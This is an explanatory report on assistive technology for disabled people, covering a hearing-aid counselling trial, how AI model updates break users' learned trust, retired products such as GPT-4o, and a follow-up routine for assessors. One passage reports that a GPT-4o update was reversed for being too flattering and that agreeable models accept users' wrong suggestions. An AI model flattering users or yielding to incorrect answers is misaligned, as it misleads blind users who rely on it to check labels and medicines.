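A Greek trial tested whether extra counselling helps first-time hearing aid wearers (Vassou, Iliadou and colleagues, 2024, *Randomised Controlled Trial for the Evaluation of the Efficacy of the IDA's "Living Well" tool*). It randomly assigned 60 people to two groups. Everyone received hearing aids, instruction in using and caring for them, and follow-up after four to six weeks, three months and six months. One group also discussed photographs of everyday situations with the audiologist and worked out ways of coping with difficult conversations.

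| After six months | Extra counselling | Usual counselling | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing handicap score (lower is better) | 24.9 | 29.7 | 0.23 better |
| Hours of use a day | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.09 more |
| Satisfaction | 8.0 | 8.2 | 0.17 lower |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a large difference (0.8 standard deviations), so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit. Six-month handicap scores were also missing for 12 of the 30 people in the usual group and four of the 30 in the other, and the people who dropped out may have been doing worse. Participants liked the counselling, and 92% said it let them discuss situations that mattered to them, but this doesn't show that it changed how they used their hearing aids.

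Regular check-ups have better support. In the wheelchair trial that Boccardi and colleagues describe, users who received them had no accidents for a year. The results may differ because a loose bolt found at a check-up can be fixed the same day, while advice about conversations works only if people change a habit.

Both groups in the Greek trial had basic training, so the result is not evidence that people can do without it. Most users of AI apps get no training. Hsueh and colleagues note that a US government agency counts assessment, customisation, repair and training as part of assistive technology, but an app store supplies only the software. Barak Ventura and colleagues write that many apps come without training and that Meta's smart glasses, which can describe what is in front of the wearer, also lack structured training.

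Zhou, Richard and colleagues (2025), in *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, surveyed 501 autistic adults in the US, whose tools ranged from noise-cancelling headphones to reminder apps and ChatGPT. Of these adults, 436 (87%) had never received professional help with obtaining or using assistive technology. Even if that figure includes all 175 people who had never used assistive technology, at least 261 of the 326 who had used it never received such help.

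### How an update can undo calibration

A user who has learned where a tool fails can lose the benefit of that knowledge when the maker changes the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, borrowed an idea from software engineering to describe this. Programmers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. By analogy, an AI update is compatible with a user's experience if the new version still gets right everything that the old one got right and she had learned to trust. To measure compatibility across all cases, they use a score:

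compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

They tested the effect in an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice would break even on average. Players could make money only by learning which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

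Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Players did better when the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares. When it failed on objects the old version had got right, they did worse than players whose Marvin had never changed.

Performance settled again as players learned the new pattern, because they saw the result after every object. A blind woman reading labels usually gets no such feedback. Imagine that she reads 1,000 labels, 800 on flat boxes and 200 on curved bottles. She knows that her app often misreads bottles, so a neighbour checks all of those and catches every error. She uses the answers for boxes unchecked. Then the maker updates the app (the numbers are invented):

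| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 800 boxes, which she does not check | 8 | 32 |
| Errors on 200 bottles, which the neighbour checks | 80 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| Wrong answers she acts on | 8 | 32 |

The app now makes fewer than half as many errors, but she acts on four times as many errors as before. The compatibility score may not show the problem either. If all 32 errors on boxes are new and there are no new errors on bottles, the score is 880 out of 912, or 96%.

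If the neighbour checked the boxes instead of the bottles, she would act on only 10 wrong answers, but he would have to check 800 labels instead of 200. It would be more practical to have him check all medicine, whatever the packaging.

Later research found the same pattern in language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of small, freely available models. In five pairs, average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points. Yet on one set of programming problems, the older models each solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of the problems the older models had solved. One older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor named the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tested several ways of predicting which answers would go wrong,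 and none worked best for every task and update.

Small updates need testing too. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more newly wrong answers when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

An update can also weaken the ways users check a model's answers. Some blind users test an answer by suggesting a different one, but a more agreeable model is more likely to accept the suggestion whether or not it is right. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering or agreeable.

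### Whether users notice

People are poor at telling that a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people use facial recognition to find matches for historical photographs, while the software switched at random between an old model and a new one. Participants said the model had changed in 57% of the cases where it had, and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't. They couldn't tell even though the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20. They had only eight searches each, so a daily user might do better, though she would have to remember how the tool used to behave.

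*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that updates pose the greatest risk to users who know a system well and feel confident in it, because the change makes their understanding of it outdated.

Showing people the right examples helps them notice when an update has made a system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a computer player's moves in a simple game and received an updated player. Some then watched the old and new versions in the situation they had just corrected, while others watched them in a situation where the two versions' scores differed most. When the update had made the player worse overall, 42.0% of the first group chose the old version, which was better, compared with 72.7% of the second. The maker of a description app could similarly publish a few photographs that the old version read correctly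 and the new one does not. Unlike the participants, who could see both versions play, a blind user would also need to be given the correct answers.

The woman with the boxes didn't know that anything had changed, but some disabled users notice an update because it makes the tool harder to use. One respondent to Zhou and colleagues' survey gave up a tool after "the updates made it less user-friendly for my needs". The survey doesn't report how many others stopped for this reason.

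### When the maker gives up the product

Microsoft's Soundscape used sound to tell blind pedestrians about walking routes and nearby places. Barak Ventura and colleagues report that Microsoft discontinued Soundscape but kept Seeing AI, although both had strong support among users. Soundscape's users lost a way of learning what was around them as they walked, but they still had their canes, guide dogs and other navigation apps. A community version of Soundscape is now available.

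Toyota cancelled BLAID before it went on sale. The wearable device was meant to give blind people information that canes, guide dogs and basic GPS could not. Nobody had come to rely on it, so people lost only a future option. Barak Ventura and colleagues see a less direct harm when large companies enter and leave the market, which puts pressure on smaller companies whose products might have lasted.

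Second Sight's decision to end support for its retinal implants had more serious consequences. These implants stimulate the retina electrically to give some blind people a limited form of sight. If one fails without the maker's support, the user can lose that sight and be left with a device in her eye that only surgery can remove. She can go back to a cane, a dog or a sighted helper, but she can't switch to another company's implant the way she could switch apps.

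A more recent case is GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that some disabled people used as assistive AI. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. From September, ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users two weeks' notice, less than the time participants in the Greek hearing aid trial waited for their first follow-up visit.

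Users quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) had learned the model's quirks and worked out how to prompt around them, but this knowledge did not carry over to its successor.

In the *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report*, 90% of users with disabilities or health conditions had looked for an alternative to GPT-4o, and 95% of those said no other model could adequately replace it. The figures come from a survey of 604 people. The #keep4o community, which campaigned to save the model, describes the survey as community-led. People who had found a good substitute had little reason to take part, so the true share without an adequate replacement is probably lower.

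Users could fall back on another model, in ChatGPT or elsewhere. OpenAI did not at first change the service that lets other companies build on its models, so apps that used GPT-4o could keep it for longer. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI stopped offering these companies the version that followed ChatGPT's updates. According to Wu, the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

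Wu cites research on software interfaces which recommends that makers warn users and name an alternative before removing the old version. Makers of assistive AI could do the same, and could also keep both versions running for a period so that users can compare them on their own tasks.

### Signs of harmful dependence

An assessor should look at what would happen if the tool made a mistake or stopped working. Heavy use is not a warning sign in itself, since someone who spends all day in a wheelchair relies on it heavily and is better off for it.

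A user may have no fallback, or one that wouldn't work in practice. For example, a man might name his neighbour as his backup although he hasn't asked the neighbour for anything in a year. Ringing the neighbour on an ordinary evening and timing how long it takes to get a label read is a better test than asking whether the neighbour would help.

The skills needed for the fallback may have lapsed. Someone who relies on an app may forget how to label tins by touch or follow a route without spoken directions, although she cannot lose the ability to read print if she never had it. An AAC user may get out of practice at using a paper board, and a wheelchair driver at steering unaided.

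Users may leave important answers unchecked, often because their caution wears off. One interviewee in *More Than Just Access* had been wary of photographing things like a card but now did so more often because "convenience kind of wins." That concern was about privacy, but caution about accuracy could fade in the same way. The paper warns that trust earned on small tasks may spread to important ones. Going through the last five medicine labels with the user will reveal more about her checking habits than asking whether she is careful.

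A user's assistive tools may also all depend on a single supplier. This can be hard to spot because two apps with different names may run on the same model, so one company's decision could change both on the same day. An AAC user should find out whether she can export her saved phrases to another maker's device.

### Lost skills and gained independence

To show that assistive AI erodes skills, a study would have to test what people can do without the tool before they start using it and again a year or more later. Interview studies such as *More Than Just Access* record how people use AI and what they think of it, so they cannot show whether it erodes skills.

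Zhou and colleagues found that some people had gained skills from a tool rather than losing them. Of 99 usable answers about why people had stopped using a tool, 42 described personal growth or a wish for independence. One person had used a tool to practise eye contact and social behaviour, and stopped after learning all they could from it. Another chose to type slowly by hand to strengthen their muscles, which suggests they thought the tool was depriving them of exercise. These are self-reports, and most of the tools were probably not AI, but they show that a tool can teach a skill as well as replace one.

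Relying on AI can make people less dependent on each other. A blind woman who relies on her husband to read every letter may find that he is out or tired, or that the letter is about him. The 19 people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* valued asking for routine help less often and keeping some matters private. They could then save their requests for things that needed a person, such as financial or medical information. Using an app for the rest makes people more independent, provided that a helper is still available when the app fails.

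An assessor therefore shouldn't insist that someone keep practising every old skill. If a woman prefers using the app to putting tactile labels on 50 tins, the worst outcome is usually that she opens the wrong tin. The skills worth maintaining are those she would need to manage her medicine, get home and call for help.

### A follow-up routine

The routine below adds safety checks to the task-by-task questions for 30, 90 and 365 days. This proposal draws on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The example user is a blind woman with a description app.

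| When | Ask | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Which tasks have you tried, and which have you given up? What can't you get the app to do? | Watch her do her two most important tasks on her own phone, including retaking a poor photograph |
| Three months | Which answers do you now use unchecked? When did you last catch an error? | With her agreement, play her recorded descriptions with planted errors, and count how many she catches on each kind of task |
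| One year | What has changed in your sight, home or work? What would you do tomorrow without the app? | Have her do each high-stakes task once using only her fallback, and find out whether her backup app runs on a different model |
| After each major update | Does anything work differently? Can your screen reader still reach every control? | Run a set of saved photographs through the new version |

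The visits can continue after the first good result. In the Greek trial, the average handicap score of the group with usual counselling rose from 24.2 at three months to 29.7 at six. With so few people, the rise may be due to chance, but a service that stopped visiting at three months would have missed it.

When she starts using the app, a sighted helper photographs about 40 labels of the kinds she reads most, including medicines, and types out what each one says. Her screen reader can read these answers, so she can repeat the test later without help. At 30 seconds a photograph, it takes 20 minutes. The same method works for captions, using a saved recording and a transcript.

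She should look for photographs that the old version read correctly and the new one gets wrong. In the example of the boxes and bottles, testing 40 photographs of boxes that the old version had read correctly would reveal at least one new error about four times in five. Finding no errors is therefore reassuring but doesn't prove that the new version is as reliable, and she should keep checking medicine. Since makers may change a model without announcing it, she should also repeat the test every three months.

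If the new version gets a label wrong that the old one got right, she should try that label again, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If the error comes back, or if the label is for a medicine, she should have someone check every label of that kind until she has tested the new version on many more of them.
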